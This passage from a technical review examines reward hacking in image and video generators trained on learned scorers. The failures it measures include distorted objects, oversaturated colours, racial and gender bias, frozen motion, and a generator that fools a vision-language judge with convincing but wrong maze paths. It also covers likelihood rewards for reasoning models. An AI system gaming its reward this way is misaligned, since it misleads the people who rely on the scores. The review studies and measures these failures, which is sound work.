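They interpret the mismatch between scores as direct evidence of reward hacking. That seems too strong, because a lower aesthetic score may only mean that the pictures have become plainer, and the aesthetic predictor is itself an imperfect measure of quality. A better check is WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates pictures for realism, consistency with the prompt and aesthetics. On WISE, every reward improved the small model, raising its realism from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. The larger model's realism started at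 0.547. HPS lowered it to 0.475 and the detector lowered it to 0.517, while the yes/no scorer and the mixture raised it. Every reward may have helped the small model because it had more obvious faults to correct.

*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching generator. The study compared six training algorithms, each using HPS as the only reward.

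| Algorithm | HPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.358 | 0.365 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 |
| TempFlowGRPO | 0.382 | 0.357 |
| GranularGRPO | 0.385 | 0.355 |
| E-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.355 |

Algorithms that raised HPS more ended with lower CLIP scores, apart from a tie in the last two rows. This suggests that the pictures matched their prompts less well, but the evidence is mixed, because ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 1.089 to 1.324 in the E-GRPO run. However, HPS and ImageReward are both preference models and may share some of the same biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on HPS alone can oversaturate pictures. When they added CLIP as a second reward, the CLIP score rose to 0.401 and HPS still reached 0.382.

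### Distorted objects under every reward

Generators trained with each of Hong and colleagues' four rewards produced pictures with distorted objects. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. To see whether the scorers could have prevented this, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had visible distortions, or artifacts. A good scorer should give the clean picture the higher score. The accuracy column counts a tie as half correct.

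| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Yes/no scorer (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

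With 202 pairs, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57, so the HPS result is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor's accuracy is just below that range, so it may score the distorted picture higher slightly more often than the clean one. In one pair, for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290.

The detector and the yes/no scorer instead gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, they were right about three times out of four. When the scores tie, GRPO reinforces a correct racket and a bent one equally. The generator can then drift toward bent rackets, even though bending them earns no extra reward, as long as the object stays recognisable.

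Output likelihood may not fail in this way, because it could penalise a bent racket just as it penalises the misspelled words in the earlier example. Hong and colleagues didn't include it in this test, and any difference in detail between the two pictures would also affect it.

### A token likelihood that penalises artifacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It uses the token likelihood mentioned earlier, scoring a picture by how likely Qwen2.5-VL-7B is to answer "no" to a question about unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues started with a simple question and improved its wording with an automatic procedure. This procedure used examples that the model had got wrong to generate new wordings, then kept those that best separated clean pictures from distorted ones. It needed only about 200 labelled pictures and did not change the model's parameters.

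They then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for realism on WISE.

| Reward | 1B model, alone | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model, alone | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Yes/no scorer | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
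| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case, and for the larger model the addition turned the declines caused by HPS and the detector into gains. Consistency with the prompt usually rose slightly too. The aesthetic rating of the small HPS-trained model fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. Improvements were smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges. Both benchmarks use models to score the images, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

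The yes/no scorer and ArtifactReward both turn the probability of an answer into a reward, but the yes/no scorer missed most of the distortions, while ArtifactReward caught most of them. The wording of the question and any fine-tuning evidently matter a great deal. When asked generally whether a picture matches its prompt, a model can assign a high probability to "yes" even if a racket is badly drawn, while a question about artifacts leads to a different answer.

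These experiments always combined ArtifactReward with another reward. Used alone, it might favour empty pictures, because a blank wall contains no distorted objects. The other rewards kept the requested content in the picture, so the results support using token likelihoods as an additional check more than as a complete measure of quality.

### Changes to the people in the picture

Scorers can also change who appears in a picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied this in three generators that produce a picture in one step. They left the generators' parameters unchanged and adjusted the initial noise ε instead:

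ε_new = ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here G(ε, p) is the picture for prompt p, R is its score, K is a regularisation term and η is the step size. The process raises the score when λ = 1 and lowers it when λ = −1. It shows the direction in which a scorer pushes a picture, but a trained generator might move less or more in that direction.

PickScore had the largest effect on sexual content. After the optimisation, an automatic classifier flagged more pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The prompts were ordinary, such as a person holding a phone.

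To measure the effect on race, Abdel Magid and colleagues used neutral prompts, such as a doctor at work, and started from noise that produced a person from a particular group. After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked White at the start nearly always stayed that way. Optimisation with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

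A CLIP encoder classified the people by comparing each picture with photos of volunteers who had stated their own race and gender. It probably made some mistakes, and using it is especially awkward when CLIP is also the scorer. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the shift is not just a side effect of adjusting the noise.

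Scores on fixed pictures suggest that the scorers may be a source of racial and gender bias in the generators trained on them. Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even for negative words such as "dishonest". For occupations, scorers tended to give higher scores to pictures of the gender that makes up most of that occupation's US workers. The yes-token score of Lin, Pathak and colleagues ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

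In theory, we would expect this last result from a conditional likelihood. If training captions mention doctors more often beside pictures of men, a man's face is evidence for the word "doctor". Even if the difference is small, optimisation can make nearly every generated doctor a man. Suppose a man's face makes the caption 10% more probable, and the reward is the caption's log-likelihood. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a man by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Better likelihood estimates would not remove this effect, because even an accurate model of biased captions would produce it.

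*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that preference models also favour attractive faces, whatever the caption. The effect was weaker in ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Part of the effect could come from differences in the quality of the edited pictures, a limitation noted in the paper. If the annotation instructions explain the difference between models, better data collection could reduce the bias.

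Training on preference scores can make an image generator add people to pictures that shouldn't have any. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3. After 500 steps, the model generated a picture with a person in it from a prompt for a conical chef's hat behind a round snowball, and HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. Zhang and colleagues show a similar case in which a different generator, trained with HPS, was prompted for a papaya dressed as a sailor and produced a person holding a papaya. These are single examples, and the papaya prompt is easy to misinterpret, but they fit Kao and colleagues' observation that standard preference models often overvalue compositions centred on people.

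The same HPSv3 run looked useful on one benchmark of how well pictures follow instructions and harmful on another. On short prompts, its score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++. Its TIIF score for rendering written text rose from 45.7 to 62.0, while its UniGenBench++ score for style fell from 87.6 to 81.2. Training on PickScore instead also raised the TIIF score but left the UniGenBench++ score at 61.0.

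### Larger scorers

Many of these scorers are small by current standards, so better ones might avoid some of their failures. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that they do. Their scorer is a vision-language model that takes two pictures for the same prompt and instructions on what to check, then answers whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". The comparison picture is one of the best of up to 16 candidates produced by the generator before training.

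Wu and colleagues built scorers with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used them to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. People checked whether the generated images contained the main elements of 240 prompts. The table gives the resulting scores out of 100, and each scorer's accuracy on preference pairs from datasets it wasn't trained on.

| Size of scorer | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Scorer's accuracy on other datasets |
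|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 74.9 | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | 72.4 | 75.3 | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 | 71.9% |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 | 71.9% |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.9% |

This is good evidence that a yes-token score can improve a generator and that larger scorers help, because people measured the result. The gains appeared even though Wu and colleagues trained the generators with gradients from the scorer, a method that researchers suspect of encouraging reward hacking. The yes-token format seems to matter less than the scorer's size. With an 8-billion-parameter scorer, Seedream reached 80.7 when an added output layer produced the score, 81.0 when the score was the probability of "yes", and 81.6 when the scorer also had a picture for comparison.

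The claim that large scorers resist reward hacking has weaker support. It relies on the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training steps, which should fall if a generator produces nearly identical pictures with high scores. In the experiments, the variance fell early with the smallest scorers and stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter one.

A low variance can also be a sign of success. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for a mean of 0.5 but only about 0.02 for a mean of 0.98. A generator that really beats the comparison picture almost every time will therefore have a low variance. A high variance doesn't rule out hacking either, since a generator could exploit the scorer on some prompts and fail on others. Larger scorers may also just spread their scores more widely. Comparing the pictures themselves would test diversity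 more directly.

The human ratings cover only whether the requested elements are present. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work, and they don't measure distorted objects, written captions or changes to the people shown. Oversaturated pictures from HPS-trained generators could do well on their test, and so could pictures with bent rackets. Their results suggest that a large scorer is less likely to reward a picture with a missing object, but they provide little evidence about the other failures in this section.

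### More specific questions

Kao and colleagues tried to improve the questions instead of enlarging the scorer. They gave a vision-language model pairs of pictures with a known human preference and had it propose rules that might explain the choice. A statistical procedure then kept the rules that best predicted people's choices and gave each one a weight w. The reward for picture y and prompt x is

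w₁ P(yes | rule 1, x, y) + w₂ P(yes | rule 2, x, y) + …

Learning the rules required only 256 preference pairs. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the scorer, rules from HPSv3's preference data raised Stable Diffusion's UniGenBench++ score on short prompts from 61.0 to 62.7, whereas HPSv3 had lowered it. The TIIF score was 71.6 with the rules and 68.8 with HPSv3. For the chef's hat prompt, the generator kept the requested objects and added no person.

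Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose among pictures from four models for each of 20 prompts. The models were the original, one trained on a conventional preference score, one trained on rules from an earlier method, and one trained on the new rules. People picked the picture from the model trained on the new rules 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is direct evidence that people liked its pictures more, although the number of prompts is small.

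The method still depends on human preferences to determine which questions count and how much. Without such data, someone would have to choose good questions for a likelihood reward in advance. Kao and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that this choice matters a lot. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored one picture at a time without learned rules, it gave the higher score to the picture people preferred in only 26.5% of pairs, and most of the other pairs were ties. With the rules, it did so in 62.5%.

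### Which failures depend on the scorer

The style of the pictures depends heavily on the scorer. HPS led to saturated colours, the aesthetic predictor to artwork, and the detector to simple scenes, and each scorer's training or purpose plausibly explains the result. There is therefore little reason to expect saturated colours from a reward based on output likelihood, which favours smooth areas and low detail. Written words in the pictures are a risk only if the scorer responds to them, and even then they don't always appear. Hong and colleagues don't describe any written captions in the run with their yes/no scorer.

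The training algorithm also affects the amount of damage. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm merges some denoising steps so that the pictures in a group differ more from each other. A variant that always merged two steps reached almost the same reward as the standard version (an HPS of 0.382 versus 0.391), but its pictures matched their prompts much less well, with a CLIP score of 0.290 versus 0.355.

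Image generators trained on very different scorers have produced distorted objects and a narrower range of pictures. Theory predicts a narrower range for any reward, so likelihood rewards should have the same problem unless something in the training preserves diversity. The distortions have a cause more specific to these experiments, whose scorers put little or no reliable penalty on them. Experiments would need to show whether output likelihood does better, and Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs would be a simple first test.

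## Video generators trained on learned quality scores

Unlike an image generator, a video generator can raise some rewards by reducing motion. Viewers want the frames of a video to fit together, without flicker or objects that change shape, and many scorers measure this by how similar neighbouring frames are, which in a frozen clip are identical. Motion collapse is the loss of movement in generated video while the reward rises. Several scorers have caused it, though not in every generator trained on them.

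### Why a still clip can score well

VBench, a widely used set of automatic video tests, measures smoothness by removing every other frame and having another model fill the gaps, as *Autoregressive View Model* (2026) describes. The score is higher when the filled-in frames are closer to the removed ones. A static video can score well because the gaps are trivial to fill when nothing moves. *Free4D* (2025) notes that a static video can also do well on VBench's consistency tests, so it reports the amount of movement alongside those scores.

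Scorers made for still images have a related weakness. A simple way to apply them to video is to score each frame separately and take the average:

R(video) = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(x_T)] / T

When a clip's score is the average of its frames' scores, a clip that repeats its best frame throughout scores at least as high as the original, because an average can't exceed the largest value. Movement itself adds nothing to the score, and lowers it when it blurs a frame or leaves a person in an awkward pose.

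Scorers trained on human choices between videos don't necessarily avoid the problem. According to *DenseDPO* (2025), people tend to prefer slow clips without visible faults to lively clips with them. This is reasonable, since movement gives a generator more chances to distort a limb, but a scorer trained on these choices may learn to reward slowness itself. *DenseDPO* tested this on 10,000 videos by repeating one frame of each for its full length. VisionReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, favoured the static copies over the originals by a sizeable margin.

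### Frozen and partly frozen copies

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, measured this preference in video editing, where a model changes an existing video according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking person's coat, the person should keep walking. They built a "motion ladder" from each of 120 edits made by eight models. Each ladder contains the original edit and three copies of the same length. The hold-2 copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice, the hold-4 copy keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout.

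The capture rate is the share of cases in which one of the three copies gets the highest score. Random scoring would give 75%. The other columns give the share of pairs in which the original scored higher than a particular copy, where random scoring would give 50%. The slow-motion copy, which is not part of the ladder, runs at a fifth of the original speed and blends neighbouring frames to keep the motion smooth.

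| Scorer | Capture rate | Original over hold-2 | Original over frozen | Original over slow motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 97% | 6% | 1% | 34% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| VideoScore | 80% | 58% | 50% | 74% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% | 40% |

The composite reward combines agreement with the instruction, preservation of the source video and consistency between frames. Without the consistency term, its capture rate fell to 62%. One measure of consistency compares neighbouring frames using features from DINO, an image model. The average similarity between these frames was 0.869 in the original videos, 0.919 in the hold-2 copies, 0.950 in the hold-4 copies and 1.000 in the frozen copies.

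Partial freezing raises the score because about half of the neighbouring pairs in a hold-2 copy are identical and score 1. The other half compare frames that were two steps apart in the original. The average over all pairs is 0.919, so the similarity of these frames is about 0.84. Doubling the distance between two frames therefore lowers their similarity only from 0.87 to 0.84, while repeating a frame raises it from 0.87 to 1. A generator can raise this score gradually, without ever producing a completely frozen clip.

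More surprisingly, VideoReward's motion-quality score, which is meant to judge movement, rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen copies. Its text-alignment score fell as motion disappeared, partly offsetting that rise in the overall score. Li and colleagues count the overall scores of both VideoScore and VideoReward as biased toward stillness. Both capture rates are close to the 75% expected from guessing, so VideoScore seems better described as neutral. VideoReward, however, gave the hold-2 copy the higher score in 65% of pairs, which is more than chance would explain.

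Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language model, did better only on the obvious case, the frozen copies. On edits from UniVideo, another editing model, it gave the originals an average of 5.29 out of 7, the frozen copies 3.71, and the hold-2 copies 5.38.

Li and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of clips with the editing instruction and asked which clip carried it out better. The raters chose the original in 96% of votes against hold-2 copies and 98% against hold-4 copies. In pairs that included a partly frozen copy or one with motion borrowed from another video, the composite matched the majority's choice only 32% of the time, and the motion-quality score only 23%.

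These votes show that the scorers are wrong about the held copies, but the raters may have disliked those copies partly because they stutter. A generator in training could instead produce smooth, slow movement, which is closer to the slow-motion copies. The raters didn't judge the slow-motion copies, and the observation in *DenseDPO* suggests that people would be more forgiving of them.

### What happened in training

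Li and colleagues then trained two editing systems directly on the scorers' gradients. The table gives the change in the amount of motion. The UniVideo results cover only clips that originally had real motion.

| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| RAFT-based motion consistency | −35% | −88% |

The RAFT network estimates optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between two frames. The composite reduced motion by 61% on the UniVideo clips that started with real motion, and by 28% on all UniVideo clips. The CLIP score for agreement with the prompt rose by 0.05 at the same time, so someone checking only that score would have thought the edits had improved.

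The samples are small. Li and colleagues report that their reward preserved motion better than the composite on every UniVideo clip with real motion, with a sign-test p-value of 0.016. Six clips would give this value, since (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.016. The CogVideoX-2b results come from eight clips.

Training CogVideoX-2b on the same composite increased motion, although the composite strongly favored frozen copies. So even a nearly universal bias on fixed clips doesn't determine the effect of training. The composite also rewards agreement with the instruction and the source, and these terms may have been easier to raise on that system, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

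Selecting the best of several finished edits caused no comparable loss of motion, probably because none of the normal outputs resembled the artificially frozen copies. When Li and colleagues instead adjusted the starting noise of a single edit to raise the composite score, motion fell by 55%.

### Giving the scorer frame differences

To find out why learned scorers miss mild freezing, Li and colleagues examined the internal features of their own preference model, which uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. A simple classifier could tell originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy using these features. For the hold-2 and hold-4 copies, accuracy was 52.9%, which is about chance. Training the model to prefer the originals didn't help with hold-2 copies either, so they gave it an additional input:

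Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t)

This is the difference between each frame and the next, and the tanh function keeps large differences within a fixed range. A repeated frame gives a difference of zero.

They trained the new model on pairs in which the original should beat a held or frozen copy. These pairs alone could teach it that more movement is always better, so they added copies with fake motion, shifting each frame by up to 6 pixels and rotating it by up to 2 degrees at random. A further term kept the scores close to those of the earlier preference model, so that the scorer wouldn't forget other aspects of quality. Removing one component at a time gave these results:

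| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Prefers original to fake motion | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| No frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| No fake-motion examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| No link to the earlier scores | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete model had a capture rate of 0% on the ladder. The ladder partly tests what the model was trained on, although the edits came from systems not used in its training. The model also scored the originals above videos with three kinds of suppressed motion absent from its training in 91% to 100% of cases, which is a stronger result. Using it as the reward changed motion by 1% on UniVideo and 9% on CogVideoX-2b. Li and colleagues didn't report human ratings of the edits after training, so there is evidence that motion survived, but not that people preferred the results.

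The composite's correlation with human ratings of ordinary edits was 0.55, almost the same as the new model's 0.57, yet the composite gave nearly every frozen copy the higher score. Developers usually choose a scorer by how well it agrees with people on normal outputs, and in this case that test did not reveal the problem.

### Movement lost under HPSv3

Text-to-video generation has no source clip to show how much movement is right. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Wan2.1-1.3B to raise HPSv3, the image preference score from the previous section, averaged over the best-scoring 30% of frames. They measured movement with Dynamic Degree, the percentage of clips that VBench classes as dynamic. As another check, they used VideoAlign's motion-quality score, which comes from the same research as VideoReward.

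| Training algorithm | HPSv3 | Dynamic Degree | Motion-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

The algorithms that raised the reward more also removed more movement. The differences in lost movement may therefore reflect how far each algorithm raised the reward, and the less damaging ones might have removed as much movement with more training.

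The VisionReward score, which was not used in training, rose from 1.26 to 5.11 under FlowAWR. VisionReward preferred static copies in the *DenseDPO* test, so its score would be expected to rise if the clips had simply stopped moving. The increase is therefore not the independent evidence of improvement that a scorer left out of training would normally provide. The motion-quality score also rose, as it did on the motion ladder. Some of the improvement may still be real, because the individual frames may look better, but neither score can show that the motion improved.

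Fu and colleagues tried two rewards aimed at movement. Adding a RAFT-based motion reward to HPSv3 slowed the fall in Dynamic Degree but didn't stop it. Training on VideoAlign's motion-quality score instead raised that score while Dynamic Degree fell. Li and colleagues' ladder could have predicted this failure before any training.

Their own method, GraftOOD, adds example videos for the generator to imitate. In about a sixth of the groups of eight clips, they replaced four of the generator's clips with finished videos, many from stronger generators such as Seedance and Kling. The generator learns to reproduce these directly, while the reward applies only to its own clips. Dynamic Degree ended at 44.41 and HPSv3 at 7.32, so the generator kept most of its movement with a moderate loss of reward. Using such groups half the time raised Dynamic Degree to 48.68 but lowered HPSv3 to 6.68. The generator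 also learns from better generators' videos, so the gain in HPSv3 over the untrained model doesn't come only from the reward.

Other training methods have had milder versions of the problem. *CoRe* (2026) reports that with its method, Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9 in one setting.

### What Dynamic Degree measures

VBench estimates the optical flow between neighbouring frames and averages the fastest 5% of pixels. *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) gives the exact rule. A pair of frames counts if this average exceeds

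6 × min(height, width) / 256

pixels, and a clip is dynamic if enough pairs count. For a clip of 832 by 480 pixels, the threshold is 11.25 pixels. With 41 frames at 8 frames per second, at least 10 of the 40 pairs must exceed it. That corresponds to 90 pixels per second, at which an object would take about nine seconds to cross the picture.

Dynamic Degree classifies each clip as either dynamic or static, so slowing an object from 12 pixels per frame to 11 changes the clip's classification, but slowing it from 40 to 20 doesn't. At a Dynamic Degree of 4.86, about 95% of the clips were classified as static, though many of them could contain gentle movement. Some prompts, such as one for a quiet portrait, don't call for much movement anyway.

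High values are just as ambiguous, because the measure counts camera movement and doesn't distinguish a running animal from a melting one. A variant of Fu and colleagues' method that used Flash-GRPO reached a Dynamic Degree of 58.26, well above the original generator's value, but one of the example clips shows deformed characters. Fu and colleagues suggest that such deformation may have inflated the value.

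A reward for motion can replace one failure with another. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, warn that a generator given such a reward too early or too strongly may produce flicker or camera shake. Even useful movement can lower stability scores. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) describes a sampling method that restores motion, but on two of the main models tested, subject-consistency scores fell as Dynamic Degree rose.

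### Balancing several rewards

Developers of a large video generator had met the problem earlier. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, shows that training on HPSv3 alone pushed the generator toward static output. The remedy was to train on several rewards together:

- two versions of HPSv3, one for visual quality and one for agreement with the caption
- a motion-quality score from a model related to VideoAlign, retrained on the company's own data
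- a text-alignment score from a similar model

The developers gave the motion scorer only greyscale video because they had found that it gave higher scores to certain colours. They computed a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, then added them using fixed weights. A static clip with beautiful frames could score higher on HPSv3 but lower on motion quality.

The report illustrates the benefit with example videos and rising reward curves. Neither shows how much movement remained, and the motion scorer is itself one of the rewards. Fu and colleagues' result with VideoAlign suggests that this scorer may prefer stillness, which would add to the problem. LongCat-Video's version was retrained on new data, which may have corrected this. Running the retrained scorer on a motion ladder would be an easy way to find out.

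### Convincing movement along the wrong path

Scorers don't always give still videos higher scores. In *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a video generator had to solve mazes by showing a ball moving from start to goal. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations, then compared different rewards for further training. One reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model used to judge whether the video showed the maze being solved. Another used an object tracker to compare the ball's path with the correct one.

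| Training | Correct path throughout | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Then the vision-language scorer | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Then the path checker | 61.1% | 75.0% |

The generator trained with the vision-language scorer learned to show the ball moving smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths. The movement looked enough like a solution to get a high score. In one example, the scorer reported no glitches and gave a perfect 1.0 to a video with visible faults.

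This scorer wrote out an analysis and a score, so its reward wasn't the probability of a "yes" token. Using a probability would make the reward more finely graded but wouldn't help if the scorer couldn't follow the path through the maze. The scorer is also small and old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model might well solve the maze itself and notice the error.

The path checker also had gaps. Liu and colleagues included a term for keeping the maze unchanged, since a generator could otherwise clear a path by removing walls. On most types of maze, the layout stayed as stable as before or became more stable. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, measured stability fell from 94.1% to 73.0% even with this term, while the share of correct solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause, and some of those solutions may have relied on changes to the puzzle.

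### How close consistency is to a next-frame likelihood

A consistency score is itself a likelihood under a very crude model of video. Suppose the model expects every frame to repeat the one before, and its probability density for the next frame's features depends only on their cosine similarity to the current ones:

log p(next | current) = k × similarity + constant

with k greater than zero. Adding this up over a clip gives the total similarity of neighbouring frames, apart from a constant. Among clips of the same length, the DINO consistency score therefore ranks them exactly as this model's likelihood does, and a frozen clip always comes first.

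A trained video model uses earlier movement to improve its predictions. After several frames of a falling ball, it should assign a low probability to a sudden stop. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (2026) tested a related case with V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts the features of future frames. The model was given the start of a clip, followed by a ball that either stopped at the height of a platform or fell past it. Its prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped, both over an opening, where stopping is impossible, and over a solid platform, where the ball should stop. Stillness therefore isn't always the most predictable outcome, but the error in this test depended on the ball's path rather than on whether the movement was physically possible.

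Likelihood also favours still clips more than consistency scores do, because it depends on how certain the model's prediction was as well as how far the frame is from it. Suppose a model is twice as precise about the next frame in still scenes as in moving ones, and each frame has 3,072 values. Every frame of a still clip then gains 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,100 nats. If only one training video in 1,000 is still, that rarity lowers the log-likelihood of the whole clip by just 6.9 nats. Even if the model had accurately learned that most videos move, the ranking would hardly change.

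A text-to-video generator can also choose how its clip begins. The ball's sudden stop is improbable only because the ball was already falling. If the clip instead opens with a scene in which nothing has started to move, continued stillness is probable. Similarly, some robots trained with a likelihood reward learned to stay still.

V-JEPA 2's prediction errors have served as a reward for video generation. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) used them to steer generation and then to choose the clip with the lowest error out of 16. *PhysForce* (2026) trained a generator on them. It argues that the error measures learned dynamics rather than just smoothness, since smooth movement can also produce large errors. However, its reward counts errors only in regions where something relevant should change, and a separate gate removes clips that are static, move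 too much or look degraded. Both additions improved its measures of physical accuracy, which suggests that the prediction error alone did not sufficiently guard against still clips.

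## Text and image generators rewarded with likelihood itself

Most scorers in the last three sections predict human ratings, compare a picture with its caption or measure how similar frames are. Fewer experiments have rewarded a generator with likelihood itself, and much of that work used language models. For text, rewarding the probability of a known correct answer works about as well as checking the model's answers, but rewarding the probability of the model's own words has led to empty repetition. Image generators can be trained in a similar way on the likelihood of their own images, with mixed results.

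### The probability of a known answer

A language model trained to reason writes out its working and then an answer. The usual reward is 1 if the answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. This requires a checker that recognises equivalent answers, which is hard to build for subjects such as law or biology. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, replaced the checker with a likelihood. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning z for a question q. The training program then puts the reference answer a* in place of the model's own answer and computes

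R = p(a* | q, z)

VeriFree rewards reasoning with the probability that the model gives the correct answer after it. If only one wording counts as correct, this equals the average reward from a checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When the probability is 0.3, for example, the checker awards 1 in three out of ten cases on average, while VeriFree awards 0.3 every time, so VeriFree's reward is less noisy.

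Each update makes well-rewarded reasoning more probable and trains the model to give the reference answer after that reasoning. VeriFree weights this second part by R. Some earlier methods always gave it full weight, which Zhou and colleagues suspect is harmful. For example, if the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain but the correct answer is 6, full weight trains the model to write 6 after an argument for 7.

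The VeriFree experiments trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the method with using a separate checking model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the largest model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checker. The smallest reached 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checker. The training answers all had fewer than seven tokens, which keeps their probabilities from becoming tiny.

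VeriFree rewards a language model with the likelihood of the reference answer given the model's reasoning, much as an image generator can be rewarded with the likelihood of a caption given its picture. Stating the answer in the reasoning provides the strongest possible evidence for it, and writing the caption in the picture can do the same for the caption. But the language model isn't given the reference answer during training, so it must work out or guess the answer before it can state it. An image generator is given the caption as its prompt and can simply copy it into the picture. The success of reference-answer rewards is therefore weak evidence that caption likelihoods are safe for images.

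Even for text, this reward gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the model to "1.6" scores badly. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, results improved only slightly. *RLPR* (2025) reduces the penalty for different wording by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If nine tokens in a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.9 and one unexpected synonym has 0.01, the product is 0.004, and even its tenth root, which corrects for length, is only 0.57. The plain average is 0.81, so one synonym lowers the reward much less.

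*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, reports that this average separated correct from wrong answers to general questions with a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a checking model and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. The review adds that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

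### Probability or log-probability

A reward can also use the logarithm of the answer's probability. The two versions rank answers to one question identically, but they differ in how much each improvement counts. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.001 to a probability reward and 0.69 to a log-probability reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.501 adds the same 0.001 to the probability reward, but only 0.002 to the log-probability reward. The logarithm therefore gives much more weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability.

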